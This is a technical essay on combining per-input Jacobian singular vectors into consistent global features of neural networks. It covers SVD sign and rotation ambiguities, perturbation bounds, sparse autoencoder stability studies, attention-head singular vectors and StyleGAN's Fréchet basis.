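# Combining per-input singular vectors into consistent global features of a neural network

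## Local linear maps and their singular vectors

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. The input might hold the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the output a score for each thing the photograph could show. A trained network is strongly nonlinear across all its inputs, and nobody can tell what it computes by reading its weights. Near any one input, though, it behaves almost like a matrix, and mathematicians understand matrices well. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what goes on inside trained networks, therefore often study a network through the matrices that approximate it at individual inputs. But each input has its own matrix, so a finding at one input may not hold at another.

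The usual choice of matrix is the Jacobian. For a network f with n inputs and m outputs, the Jacobian J(x) is the m × n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of output i with respect to input j, taken at the input x. For a small change δ in the input,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x) δ.

The same definition applies to a single layer or to consecutive layers in the middle of a network. "Local linear map" is the broader term for a matrix used in place of the network at or near one input. This matrix is usually the Jacobian at that input.

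The singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks such a matrix into simple pieces:

J = σ₁ u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂ u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃ u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The right singular vectors v₁, v₂, … are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, and the left singular vectors u₁, u₂, … are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are non-negative strengths. Each piece takes the part of δ that lies along vᵢ, multiplies it by σᵢ and adds the result to the output along uᵢ. To first order, a unit-length change along v₁ moves the output by σ₁, the most that any input change of that length can, and a change perpendicular to every vᵢ with nonzero σᵢ does not move it. For an image classifier, v₁ is an image showing the pattern of pixel changes to which the scores are most sensitive.

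These pairs of directions can be called the network's features at a single input, but the vectors differ at a second input. This is partly because the SVD does not determine their signs or, when singular values are equal, their rotation within the shared subspace, and partly because the network's local linear map changes between inputs.

### Fixed weights, changing gates

A network with one hidden layer is enough to show where the change comes from. Let f(x) = W g(Vᵀx), where g is a fixed nonlinear function applied to each hidden unit separately. Hidden unit k takes the inner product of the input with its own weight vector Vₖ (column k of V), passes the result through g, and adds that many copies of Wₖ (column k of W) to the output. V here is a matrix of weights and has nothing to do with the right singular vectors, which textbooks often collect under the same letter. The chain rule gives

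J(x) = W diag(g′(Vᵀx)) Vᵀ = Σₖ g′(Vₖ·x) Wₖ Vₖᵀ.

The number g′(Vₖ·x) is the gate of unit k. W and V are the same for every input, so only the gates vary. For the common activation function ReLU, g(z) = max(0, z), a gate is 1 when the unit's input is positive and 0 when it is negative. Smoother functions such as GELU have gates that change gradually through intermediate values. Adding bias terms shifts the point at which a unit switches on but doesn't otherwise change the formula.

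All the Jacobians of this network therefore combine the same pairs (Vₖ, Wₖ), in different proportions. Recovering the pairs would give features that are the same at every input, which is the motivation for factorising many Jacobians jointly. The SVD of a single Jacobian also writes the matrix as a sum of output directions times input directions, but it does not recover the pairs, because it requires the directions within each set to be perpendicular. Weight vectors need not be perpendicular, and they cannot all be when there are more hidden units than dimensions.

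Take two inputs, two outputs and three ReLU units, with V₁ = W₁ = (1, 0), V₂ = W₂ = (0, 1) and V₃ = W₃ = (1, 1). Three different inputs then give:

| Input | Units with gate 1 | Rows of the Jacobian | Singular values | First right singular vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.5) | 1 and 3 | (2, 1) and (1, 1) | 2.62 and 0.38 | (0.85, 0.53) |
| (−0.5, 1) | 2 and 3 | (1, 1) and (1, 2) | 2.62 and 0.38 | (0.53, 0.85) |
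| (1, 1) | 1, 2 and 3 | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 3 and 1 | (0.71, 0.71) |

The leading singular vector turns by about 27 degrees between the first input and the second, even though the network's weights are the same. It doesn't match the weights of any hidden unit at either input. At the third input it aligns with the weights of unit 3, but the second singular vector there, (0.71, −0.71), doesn't match any unit's weights.

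Deeper ReLU networks work the same way, with one set of gates per layer. *Fast Jacobian-Vector Product for Deep Networks* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2021) writes each layer's gates as a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones. Once those matrices are fixed, each layer only multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant, and a chain of such steps reduces to a single step of the same form. So on a region, the set of inputs that share a gate pattern, the network equals Ax + b exactly, where A is the product of the weight matrices with the gate matrices in between. The Jacobian is A everywhere inside the region, so its singular vectors don't change there. At the border, at least one gate flips and the Jacobian generally jumps.

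There are too many regions to list them all and decompose each A once. Balestriero and Baraniuk put the count on the order of hundreds of thousands even for small networks, and it grows as units and layers are added. In practice, one computes Jacobians at whatever inputs one has and hopes that they are representative.

Balestriero and Baraniuk themselves wanted a faster way to find how the output changes along a direction u without calculating derivatives. They record the gates at x and keep them fixed while running the network on a second input. With the gates fixed, subtracting the outputs for two inputs that differ by u cancels the constant b and leaves Au. This ran about twice as fast as the best alternative, on average over 13 architectures. Holding the input-dependent factors fixed also produces an exact linear map for a language model.

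### An exact linear map for a language model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector called an embedding. It uses the embeddings to compute an output vector, which it converts into probabilities for the next token. Current models are transformers, which do not have the linear regions that ReLU networks have. Their activation functions are smooth, their normalisation layers divide a vector by a measure of its spread, and their attention layers mix tokens in proportions that depend on the tokens.

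Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, found a way round this, and a revised version, Golden's *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, checks it at higher precision. Each of those operations has the form A(x)·x, an input-dependent factor times the input itself. The activation function Swish, for instance, is z · sigmoid(βz), where the sigmoid acts as a gate on z. In a normalisation layer the factor is one over the spread. In attention it is the set of mixing proportions, which multiply a linear function of the tokens. Golden runs the model on a prompt, freezes all these factors at the values they took, and then differentiates. The software treats the frozen factors as constants, so the model's output does not change and only the derivative does. He calls the result the detached Jacobian. It consists of one matrix per input token, and

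y = J₀⁺x₀ + J₁⁺x₁ + … + Jₖ⁺xₖ

reproduces the output vector y from the embeddings x₀ to xₖ. Each matrix multiplies only its own token's embedding but depends on the whole prompt. In Llama 3.2 3B each one is 3072 × 3072.

Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the input returns the output only for functions that double when their input doubles, such as a ReLU network without biases. Doubling the input to a normalisation layer leaves its output unchanged, so multiplying the layer's ordinary Jacobian by the input gives zero, whereas multiplying its detached Jacobian by the input gives the full output. For Swish with β = 1 and z = 1, the function's value and the frozen gate are both 0.731, while the true derivative is 0.928.

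That last pair of numbers also shows a limitation of the detached Jacobian. It reproduces the output at one input, but it is not the derivative, and it does not predict the effect of a small change to the input, because that change would also alter the frozen factors. Reproducing the output exactly is not enough to make a map informative. For a single token, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² maps x exactly to y but contains no information about how the network computes y from x. Golden's detached Jacobian is useful because it follows the model's own computation.

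The revised version covers Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, the largest of which is Qwen 3 14B, with further demonstrations on Phi 4, Mistral Ministral, OLMo 2 and a distilled DeepSeek R1. Relative error in double precision stayed below 10⁻¹³. The first version covered models up to a compressed Llama 3.3 70B and gave errors around 10⁻⁶ in single precision.

Golden found that the maps have very low rank. He measures this by the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest, which equals 1 when only one singular value is nonzero. Averaged over 100 short phrases, the stable rank of the matrix for the first token was 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. A stable rank of 1.01 still allows a second singular value a tenth the size of the first, so the later singular vectors may still contribute to the output. The map from the embeddings to a given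 layer has lower rank the deeper the layer is.

To interpret the singular vectors, Golden converts them into tokens. He applies the matrix that the model uses to score next tokens to each left singular vector, and finds the input embeddings closest to each right singular vector. On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The left vectors decode to "most" and "first", both reasonable continuations, and the right vectors decode to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with tokens that have no clear connection to the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B predicts "Golden", and its decoded tokens shift across the layers from general bridge words towards the geography of San Francisco. Early layers decode to nothing intelligible in any of the models.

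Much of this looks meaningful, but some of the meaning is probably read into it. For 21 of the 100 phrases, the leading left vector in both Llama 3 and Qwen 3 decoded mostly to common words that would fit grammatically, such as "the", "a" and "what" after "To see". Roughly the same would be true of any summary of a next-word predictor. Late in Qwen 3, one of the lesser vectors for the bridge prompt decodes to "Kuwait", "Nile", "Edmonton", "Saskatchewan" and "Tulsa". Golden describes the late-layer place names as locations with notable bridges. That may be right, but these five names would fit many other explanations too.

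A small steering experiment gives somewhat firmer evidence. Golden computed the detached Jacobian of a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of an unrelated prompt, and blended the result into that layer's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Llama 3.1 8B's text about a trip to Arizona included a plan to hike the "Bright Golden Gate Bridge". So a map computed at one input can carry content over to another. But the experiment shows only three examples, and it transplants the whole matrix, so the effect can't be attributed to any one singular vector.

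This analysis has to be repeated for each new prompt. Golden warns that the detached Jacobian would be extremely different even a short distance away in embedding space. One full computation for eight tokens takes about 10 seconds in Llama 3.2 3B and about 20 for the same prompt in Qwen 3 14B. An approximation that needs less compute extracts only the leading singular vectors, and it computed 16 of them for prompts of up to 100 tokens in Gemma 3 4B. Golden describes repeating the analysis across prompts as a "difficult but tractable problem of analyzing many equivalent linear systems". He leaves open how to get from many such systems to one set of features.

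### What a global feature would have to do

A global feature is a direction, or a pair of input and output directions, that keeps its meaning across inputs. The best-known attempt to find such directions, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), uses activations, the vectors inside a network, rather than Jacobians. An SAE is a small network that takes an activation vector h, computes a long list of non-negative numbers z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), nearly all of them zero, and reconstructs the vector as ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec. Training minimises the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² while keeping z sparse, through either a penalty or a hard limit on the number of active entries. The columns of W_dec form a dictionary of directions that is the same for every input. The dictionary usually has far more entries than h has dimensions, based on the superposition hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have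 dimensions by using only a few at a time.

SAEs are relevant here mainly because researchers have spent several years finding out how their features fail. Four requirements follow from that work, and they also apply to directions derived from Jacobians.

A global feature should recur on inputs that weren't used to find it. Testing this for singular vectors involves computing Jacobians at new inputs and measuring how much of them the candidate features capture. Even a good fit is weak evidence that the directions are the right ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four kinds of sparse autoencoder each explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features,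 almost all of them frequent ones.

A global feature should also reappear with a new sample of inputs or, if the method involves training, a new random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights and paired up the resulting features one to one. On a layer of Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 dictionary entries, only 30% of features had a close counterpart in the other run, compared with 42% on the much smaller Pythia 160M. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Differences in method help explain the gap. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, while Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder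 to match. Gerasimov and colleagues also used a dictionary of only 16,384 entries, and Paulo and Belrose found that overlap shrinks as dictionaries grow.

The unstable features did not recur individually, but the lower-dimensional subspace they spanned did. So a direction that fails to recur may still belong to a plane or larger subspace that does, and a method that compares only single vectors would miss that subspace.

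A feature should predict the effect of an intervention. An ordinary Jacobian does this at its own input almost by definition, because a small step ε along vᵢ moves the output by about εσᵢ along uᵢ. The requirement is a real test only when the direction is used at other inputs or with larger steps. Stable SAE features, which reappear when the SAE is retrained with a different random seed, also do better on this requirement than unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted random sets of stable features and, for comparison, four times as many unstable features, because unstable features fire less often. On held-out text, deleting the stable features hurt both the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions far more.

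Even so, passing an intervention test is limited evidence that an SAE has found the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real language-model activations with either the encoder or the dictionary frozen at random values, or with the dictionary kept close to random values. These SAEs scored 0.73 on a benchmark of targeted edits to the model, compared with 0.72 for normally trained SAEs, and 0.87 on automated ratings of interpretability, compared with 0.90. They were not wholly random, since their other parts still learned. But if mostly accidental directions can score this well, high scores do not show that the directions in a normally trained SAE are right.

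A last requirement is therefore that a method should find its features more readily in a trained network than in one with randomised weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with weights replaced by noise. In many settings the automated interpretability scores were similar, and the gap was narrowest in the larger models. The scores did not capture a real difference in later layers, where features responded to a wider range of tokens in the trained models but stayed tied to one token or a few in the randomised copies. This control matters at least as much for Jacobians. A randomised network also has fixed W and V, so its Jacobians share a common stock of directions too. Finding recurring structure in Jacobians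 therefore does not by itself show that a method has found something the network learned.

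## Why singular vectors from different inputs disagree

Suppose an image classifier's Jacobians at two photographs have leading right singular vectors that point 60 degrees apart. The network may be responding to different things in the two photographs, but the vectors can also disagree this much when the Jacobians are almost identical. This can happen because the SVD does not determine singular vectors uniquely and can turn a small difference between matrices into a large difference between vectors. A method that combines singular vectors has to remove these artefacts without removing real changes.

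Renumbering or rescaling the hidden units of a ReLU network can change its hidden activations without changing its function. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) shows that at almost every input the local affine map depends only on the function near that input. Two networks therefore have the same map wherever they compute the same function, even if their weights or architectures differ. So the numbering and scaling of hidden units do not cause disagreement between the singular vectors of input-to-output Jacobians. If a Jacobian starts or ends at a hidden layer, both it and its singular vectors do depend on the scale of the hidden units.

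### Signs

Flipping the signs of both u and v leaves the product uvᵀ unchanged, so every singular pair has two equally valid versions, and k pairs have 2ᵏ. Researchers who feed eigenvectors of graphs into neural networks have the same problem. Some flip the signs at random during training so that the network learns to ignore them, but 2ᵏ combinations are a lot to learn, according to a passage quoted in *Laplacian Canonization* (2023).

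Numerical software chooses the sign of each pair of singular vectors as a by-product of keeping the calculation stable. Bro, Acar and Kolda (2007), in *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition*, ran two standard MATLAB routines on the same small matrix and got opposite signs for the first three pairs. One of the routines has a random component, so it can give different answers for the same matrix. They also ran repeated decompositions of face photographs, each on a random 200 from a collection of 265. The second singular vector, and occasionally the third, came out as a photographic negative in some runs.

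To fix this, they point each singular vector in the direction that most of the data point. For a left vector u, they take its inner product with every column of the matrix, square each result but keep its sign, and add them up. If the total is negative, u should flip. They do the same for v with the rows. If the two totals have different signs, the one with the larger magnitude determines whether u and v both flip. With this rule, the faces came out with the same sign in every run.

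For an exact SVD, the inner product of u with column j is σ times entry j of v, so the total for u simplifies to σ² times the sum of v's squared entries, each with its original sign. The rule therefore makes whichever of u and v is more lopsided mostly positive. This works well for photographs, whose pixel values are all positive, but less well for Jacobians. A singular vector that responds to an edge in an image may have about as much negative weight on one side of the edge as positive weight on the other, and then a tiny change can reverse the sign that the rule gives. Bro and colleagues acknowledge that the sign becomes arbitrary when the inner products are close to zero.

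A more direct way to compare inputs is to pick one as a reference and flip both vectors in a pair (u, v) whenever u·u′ + v·v′ is negative, where (u′, v′) is the reference pair. Sometimes v·v′ is near 1 while u·u′ is near −1. Flipping both vectors then only moves the disagreement from u to v. The disagreement should be kept because the network responds differently at the two inputs. For example, the function f(x) = x² has derivative 2 at x = 1 and −2 at x = −1. With v = 1 at both points, u is 1 at the first and −1 at the second, because raising the input raises the output at the first point and lowers it at the second. Flipping u and v independently would erase that difference.

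Signs can't always agree across a whole set of inputs, even when the singular values are well separated. Take

f(x, y) = (x + (x² − y²)/4, y − xy/2).

Its Jacobian has rows (1 + x/2, −y/2) and (−y/2, 1 − x/2), and its singular values are 1.5 and 0.5 everywhere on the circle of radius 1. Suppose we go once around the circle in small steps, at each step choosing the sign of the leading singular vector v that agrees with the previous step. The vector turns half as fast as the input, so by the end it has turned 180 degrees and v has become −v. Any rule that assigns signs on this circle must therefore jump somewhere. The matrix vvᵀ has no jump because it is the same for v and −v.

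### Order and near-equal singular values

Software lists singular vectors in order of strength, so two of them can swap positions between inputs. If a network responds to one direction with strength 2 and to a perpendicular one with strength 1.9, and at another input the strengths are 1.9 and 2, the leading singular vector turns 90 degrees although the Jacobian barely changes. Matching the vectors by direction fixes this. One can compute the absolute cosine between every vector at one input and every vector at the other, then choose the one-to-one pairing with the largest total.

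Singular values rarely cross this cleanly. For example, in the matrix with rows (1 + t, 0.05) and (0.05, 1 − t), as t rises from −0.2 to 0.2, the two singular values approach to within 0.1 of each other at t = 0, then separate without crossing. The leading vector rotates from 83 degrees to 7 degrees. Matching by direction works when the vectors at t = −0.2 are compared with those at t = 0.2. But at t = 0 the leading vector is at 45 degrees, which is 38 degrees from one of the two vectors at each end and 52 degrees from the other, so neither is a good match.

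How far a vector turns depends on the size of the change relative to the gap between singular values. Start with a matrix that has 1.02 and 1.00 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that its leading singular vector lies along the first axis. Put 0.05 in both off-diagonal positions, and do the same to a matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal:

- [[1.02, 0.05], [0.05, 1.00]] has its leading vector about 39 degrees from the axis.
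- [[2, 0.05], [0.05, 1]] has its leading vector about 3 degrees from the axis.

The 39-degree turn makes little difference to what the first matrix does. A unit change along the old leading direction still moves the output by 1.02, compared with 1.06 along the new one.

Davis and Kahan proved a general bound in 1970 for the eigenvectors of symmetric matrices. If E is the change in the matrix, the angle θ between an eigenvector before and after satisfies

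sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / gap.

Here ‖E‖ is the largest singular value of E, and the gap is the distance from the vector's eigenvalue in the original matrix to the nearest neighbouring eigenvalue in the changed matrix. In both examples ‖E‖ is 0.05. For the first matrix, the gap is 0.061 and the bound is 55 degrees. For the second, the gap is 1.0025, so the bound is 2.9 degrees, almost exactly the true angle.

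Wedin proved the counterpart for singular vectors of arbitrary matrices in 1972. For the leading pair, the gap runs from σ₁ of one matrix to σ₂ of the other. Since these gaps mix values from both matrices, nobody can work them out from the reference input alone. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, removed that inconvenience. For symmetric matrices their bound is twice ‖E‖ divided by the smaller gap to a neighbouring eigenvalue, with all the eigenvalues taken from the original matrix. For the singular vectors of a general matrix it is

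sin θ ≤ 2(2σ₁ + ‖E‖) ‖E‖ / min(σⱼ₋₁² − σⱼ², σⱼ² − σⱼ₊₁²).

So we can compute in advance how large a change each singular vector at a reference input is guaranteed to withstand. The guarantee weakens quickly for later singular vectors, because σ₁ stays in the numerator while the squared singular values in the denominator shrink.

A large Jacobian has many small gaps between its singular values. If 3,072 singular values lie between zero and σ₁, the average gap is about 0.03% of σ₁, and a change of that size is enough to void the guarantee for a typical vector. The guarantee can survive much larger changes for the leading vector. Golden's maps for the first token in Llama 3.2 3B had an average stable rank of 1.06, and a matrix with that stable rank has a second singular value at most about a quarter as large as the first. The other 3,070 are no larger than the second, so the gaps between them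 are tiny.

### Rotating one basis onto another

When several singular values are close together, their individual singular vectors are unstable, but the subspace they span may be stable. For example, in a diagonal matrix with entries 1.02, 1.00 and 0.2, a symmetric perturbation of size 0.05 can rotate the first two singular vectors a long way within their plane. By the Davis–Kahan bound, the plane itself tilts by less than 4 degrees, because a gap of about 0.8 separates its singular values from the third.

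Principal angles measure this tilt. Let the columns of V and V̂ be orthonormal bases of two subspaces. The cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of V̂ᵀV, and they are all 1 when the subspaces coincide, regardless of the bases chosen. The matrix VVᵀ, which projects vectors orthogonally onto the subspace, is also the same for every orthonormal basis. *Sign and Basis Invariant Networks for Spectral Graph Representation Learning* (2022) uses this property by giving its networks projectors instead of eigenvectors.

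Orthogonal Procrustes alignment makes it possible to compare vectors one by one. It finds the orthogonal matrix O that minimizes the sum of squared differences between the entries of V̂O and V. The solution takes one more SVD, V̂ᵀV = PSQᵀ, which gives O = PQᵀ. *Spectral clustering and the high-dimensional stochastic blockmodel* (2010) uses this rotation to restate the Davis–Kahan theorem in terms of matrices of eigenvectors instead of angles. The alignment removes all rotation within the subspace, so the remaining squared error, 2 Σᵢ (1 − cos θᵢ), depends only on the principal angles θᵢ between the two subspaces.

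With a Jacobian, the same rotation O has to be applied to both the left and right singular vectors. If several singular values all equal σ, their part of the Jacobian is σUVᵀ, and rotating both sides leaves it unchanged because (UO)(VO)ᵀ = UVᵀ, as with a joint sign flip. The best shared rotation comes from the SVD of ÛᵀU + V̂ᵀV. If the singular values are only nearly equal, the rotated vectors are no longer singular vectors, because the diagonal matrix of singular values S becomes OᵀSO, which has off-diagonal entries. These entries are negligible for singular values of 1.02 and 1.00, but they can be large for 10 and 0.1, and the alignment would then mix a direction the network responds to strongly with one it barely responds to.

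Sign flips and swaps are orthogonal matrices too, so a single Procrustes step can undo all three artefacts. But it can also fit unrelated vectors well. For two random d-dimensional subspaces of an n-dimensional space, the squared cosines of the principal angles average d/n. Keeping 50 of 100 vectors therefore gives an average of 0.5 even with no shared structure, and keeping all 100 gives a perfect fit for any two Jacobians. An alignment score needs random subspaces as a baseline, and it is safer to align small groups of vectors whose singular values are clearly separated from the rest. The result also depends on which input serves as the reference, but averaging the subspaces themselves avoids this.

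### New gates and new regions

In a ReLU network, the smallest change in the local map happens when a single unit switches on or off. With one hidden layer, switching on unit k adds WₖVₖᵀ to the Jacobian. This matrix has rank one because its rows are all multiples of Vₖᵀ and its columns are all multiples of Wₖ. In the earlier three-unit network, the Jacobians at the inputs (1, −0.5) and (1, 1) differ by W₂V₂ᵀ, whose only nonzero entry is a 1 in the bottom right corner. This switch rotates the leading right singular vector by 13 degrees, within the Davis–Kahan bound of 38 degrees.

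In a deeper network, switching a single unit on or off also changes the Jacobian J by a rank-one matrix. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026), a paper on extracting a ReLU network's weights from its outputs, derives this for neighbouring regions. The Jacobian is J = LDR, where D is the diagonal matrix of gates in the unit's layer, R is the product of everything before those gates, and L is the product of everything after them. If only gate j switches on, entry (j, j) of D changes from 0 to 1, which adds column j of L times row j of R to J.

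In a network with one hidden layer, a unit contributes the same rank-one matrix at every input where it is active. In deeper networks, the directions it contributes also depend on which units in other layers are active. Row j of R is the unit's own weight vector in the first hidden layer, but in later layers it also depends on which earlier units are active. Column j of L depends on which later units are active, so it is fixed only in the last hidden layer.

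Whether one gate switch matters for a given singular vector depends on the size of the rank-one change to the Jacobian relative to the gap between singular values. Inputs that are far apart can differ in thousands of gates, so the difference between their Jacobians may be as large as the Jacobians themselves, in which case the perturbation bounds offer no guarantee. With smooth activation functions, even a small change in the input slightly changes nearly every gate, so the change in the Jacobian is a sum of many small rank-one terms.

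The local map can also change much more than the output does. Armenta writes the affine map at an input as a matrix with one row per class. Each row contains the derivatives of that class's score, each multiplied by its pixel's value, and a constant in the last column, so the row adds up to the score. When an image was slightly altered to fool the classifier, the squared change in this matrix was typically more than four times the squared change in the scores. Many of the individual changes cancelled in the sums. Some of the change in the matrix comes from the altered pixel values and not from the gates, but two inputs with similar outputs may still have quite different Jacobians.

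### Perfect alignment can still miss the features

Suppose a network has two features whose input directions a₁ and a₂ lie in a plane, at 0 and 60 degrees. Their output directions b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular unit vectors. The Jacobian is

J = g₁ b₁a₁ᵀ + g₂ b₂a₂ᵀ,

where the gates g₁ and g₂ depend on the input. (A gate can exceed 1 with some activation functions, such as the square of a ReLU.) The right singular vectors are the eigenvectors of JᵀJ, which here equals g₁² a₁a₁ᵀ + g₂² a₂a₂ᵀ. Three settings of the gates give:

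| Gates | Singular values | First right vector | Second right vector | First left vector, measured from b₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.22 and 0.71 | 30° | 120° | 45° |
| (2, 1) | 2.07 and 0.83 | 7° | 97° | 17° |
| (1, 2) | 2.07 and 0.83 | 53° | 143° | 73° |

None of the right singular vectors lies at 0 or 60 degrees. As long as both gates are nonzero, the first lies between the two features and the second is perpendicular to it. The left singular vectors are also mixtures, even though the output directions are perpendicular.

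Alignment does not help here, because the signs and order of the singular vectors already agree and the singular values are well separated. Averaging the three first vectors gives a direction at 30 degrees, halfway between the features. Procrustes alignment of the right vectors maps the second and third bases onto the first with zero error, because any two orthonormal bases of a plane differ by a rotation or a reflection. The resulting basis, at 30 and 120 degrees, is consistent across inputs but contains neither feature. Both features can be recovered from the three Jacobians, but only by factorising them jointly.

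The problem disappears if a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular too. Then the formula for J is already an SVD, and each feature is a singular pair at every input where its gate is open, provided that the strengths differ. Only the strengths, the order and the arbitrary signs vary between inputs. If a₁ and a₂ are not perpendicular, a dominant gate brings only its own feature close to a singular pair. With gates of 10 and 1, the first right vector is within a third of a degree of a₁, but the second is about 90 degrees from a₁ and 30 degrees from a₂.

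### When singular vectors do match features

A network's features need not be perpendicular, but training sometimes moves them closer to it. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) studies this in attention heads, the parts of a transformer that decide how much each token draws on each other token. A head scores a pair of tokens as rᵀΩs, where r is the vector of the token that draws on others and s is the vector of a token it might draw on. Ω is a product of two weight matrices and is the same for every prompt. Unlike a per-input Jacobian, it doesn't depend on gates or regions, so it is a good case for testing whether an SVD finds features even when the matrix is fixed.

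Franco and colleagues built a toy model with known features. Each token is a sum of feature vectors with random strengths. The model learns the feature vectors and the attention head together, and is trained both to reconstruct the feature strengths from the token and to attend to the right pairs. With 20 features in 10 dimensions and no attention head, the features settled into ten pairs of opposites, one pair per dimension. They then added a head that should respond when feature 0 is in one token and feature 1 is in the other. After training, Ω had one large singular value. Its left vector matched feature 0 and its right vector matched feature 1, and these two features had become perpendicular to all the others.

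The result carried over to larger cases. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs for the head to detect, all 40 features in those pairs matched singular vectors, and more important pairs had larger singular values. In a run with four pairs, the matches formed one after another, most important first. The first left singular vector settled around step 1,500 of 10,000. The second kept moving until about step 4,000, and its feature then shifted abruptly, as expected if it was becoming perpendicular to the first. The SVD's requirement of perpendicular directions did so little harm because the features moved during training.

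Franco and colleagues also proved that when the features are fixed and the head has to detect one pair, x₁ and y₁, the trained Ω has rank one and its left singular vector is proportional to Σ_X⁻¹x₁. Here Σ_X = XXᵀ, and the columns of X are all the features that can occur in the first token. The right singular vector has the same form for y₁. The inverse matrix "whitens" the features, which means it compensates for directions in which they crowd together. If the features are spread evenly over all directions (isotropic), Σ_X is a multiple of the identity and the singular vectors match x₁ and y₁ exactly.

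Two features at 0 and 60 degrees show what whitening does. If the head has to detect the feature at 0 degrees, its singular vector points to −30 degrees, perpendicular to the other feature, so the other feature doesn't interfere. The best direction for detecting a feature is therefore different from the direction that represents it. Multiplying the singular vector by Σ_X turns it back to 0 degrees, but this requires knowing Σ_X, which depends on the features one is looking for.

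Real features are far from isotropic. Franco and colleagues' guarantee of approximate alignment requires a measure of unevenness to be below 0.5. They estimated it at between 10 and 55 for GPT-2, depending on the layer, using SAE dictionary entries in place of the unknown features, so the guarantee does not apply to GPT-2. They instead tested alignment in the toy model, freezing its features at increasing levels of unevenness across GPT-2's range and training only the head. The mean cosine between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75 near the top of the range. They call this good alignment, and it is much better than chance, but a cosine of 0.75 still corresponds to an angle of 41 degrees.

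In a real language model nobody has the true features to compare against, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment. A head's score splits into one term per singular pair:

rᵀΩs = Σₖ (r·uₖ) σₖ (vₖ·s).

If singular vectors match features and only a few relevant features are present, only a few terms should be large. This was applied to the score of the attended token minus the average score of the other tokens. The test prompts came from a standard task in which two people are named, one gives something away, and the model has to name the other as the recipient.

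In Pythia 160M, they looked at heads that earlier work had identified as important for this task. The terms were spread out at the start of training and became concentrated later. By the end, one to four singular pairs were typically enough to account for the attention. When they rotated the singular vectors at random but kept the singular values, the concentration disappeared, so a few large singular values can't explain it. In GPT-2, the counts were similarly small for most heads over 128 prompts. However, the count is the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the total, so it can be small even when large positive and negative terms cancel. Their other measure avoids this problem by using the absolute size of every term, and it showed the same trend in Pythia.

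I would expect concentrated terms if singular vectors match features, but the reverse inference is weaker.

A few singular vectors could account for most of a head's attention even if none of them is a feature. For example, Franco and colleagues note that some may point in directions that are merely over-represented among the features. They did not directly examine features in the real models, but they cite other studies in which directions found this way were interpretable or affected the model's behaviour.

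The number of pairs that can each align with their own singular vector is also limited. When the toy head had to detect more pairs than it had dimensions, it gave each important pair its own singular vector and put all the least important pairs on the weakest one, where it could no longer distinguish them. In Pythia, the largest contributions to attention often came from pairs of singular vectors with some of the smallest singular values. If Jacobians behave similarly, a method that keeps only the leading singular vectors at each input may discard directions that the network relies on.

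## Averaging subspaces in StyleGAN: the Fréchet basis

One way to get global features from many local maps is to align their singular vectors and average them. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Finding the Global Semantic Representation in GAN through Fréchet Mean*, did this for StyleGAN, a family of image generators, and called the result the Fréchet basis. StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), so its generator learned to make images that a second network could not tell apart from real photographs. In the generator, an eight-layer mapping network f turns a 512-entry vector z of random noise into another 512-entry vector w = f(z), and a synthesis network turns w into an image. Adding a direction to w edits the image, and users want directions that make the same edit to every image, such as ageing a face or turning a head.

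Two earlier methods look for such directions without local maps. *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) computes w for many random z and applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the points vary most. *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (Shen and Zhou, 2020) introduces SeFa, which needs no samples. SeFa takes the weight matrix A that the synthesis network first applies to w and finds the unit directions n that maximise ‖An‖². These are the right singular vectors of A, which is the same for every image.

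Both methods find recognisable edits, but they also mix some attributes and miss others. GANSpace's second component for faces both turns the head and changes the apparent gender. SeFa found no direction for eyeglasses in an older face generator, which Shen and Zhou attribute to glasses changing too little of the image.

### The Local Basis

The Fréchet basis starts from a method for single images that Choi, Lee and colleagues introduced a year earlier in *Do Not Escape From the Manifold* (2021). They compute the Jacobian of the mapping network at z, decompose it as J = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, and keep the left singular vectors uᵢ, which are directions in the space of w. The ordered list u₁, u₂, … is the Local Basis at w.

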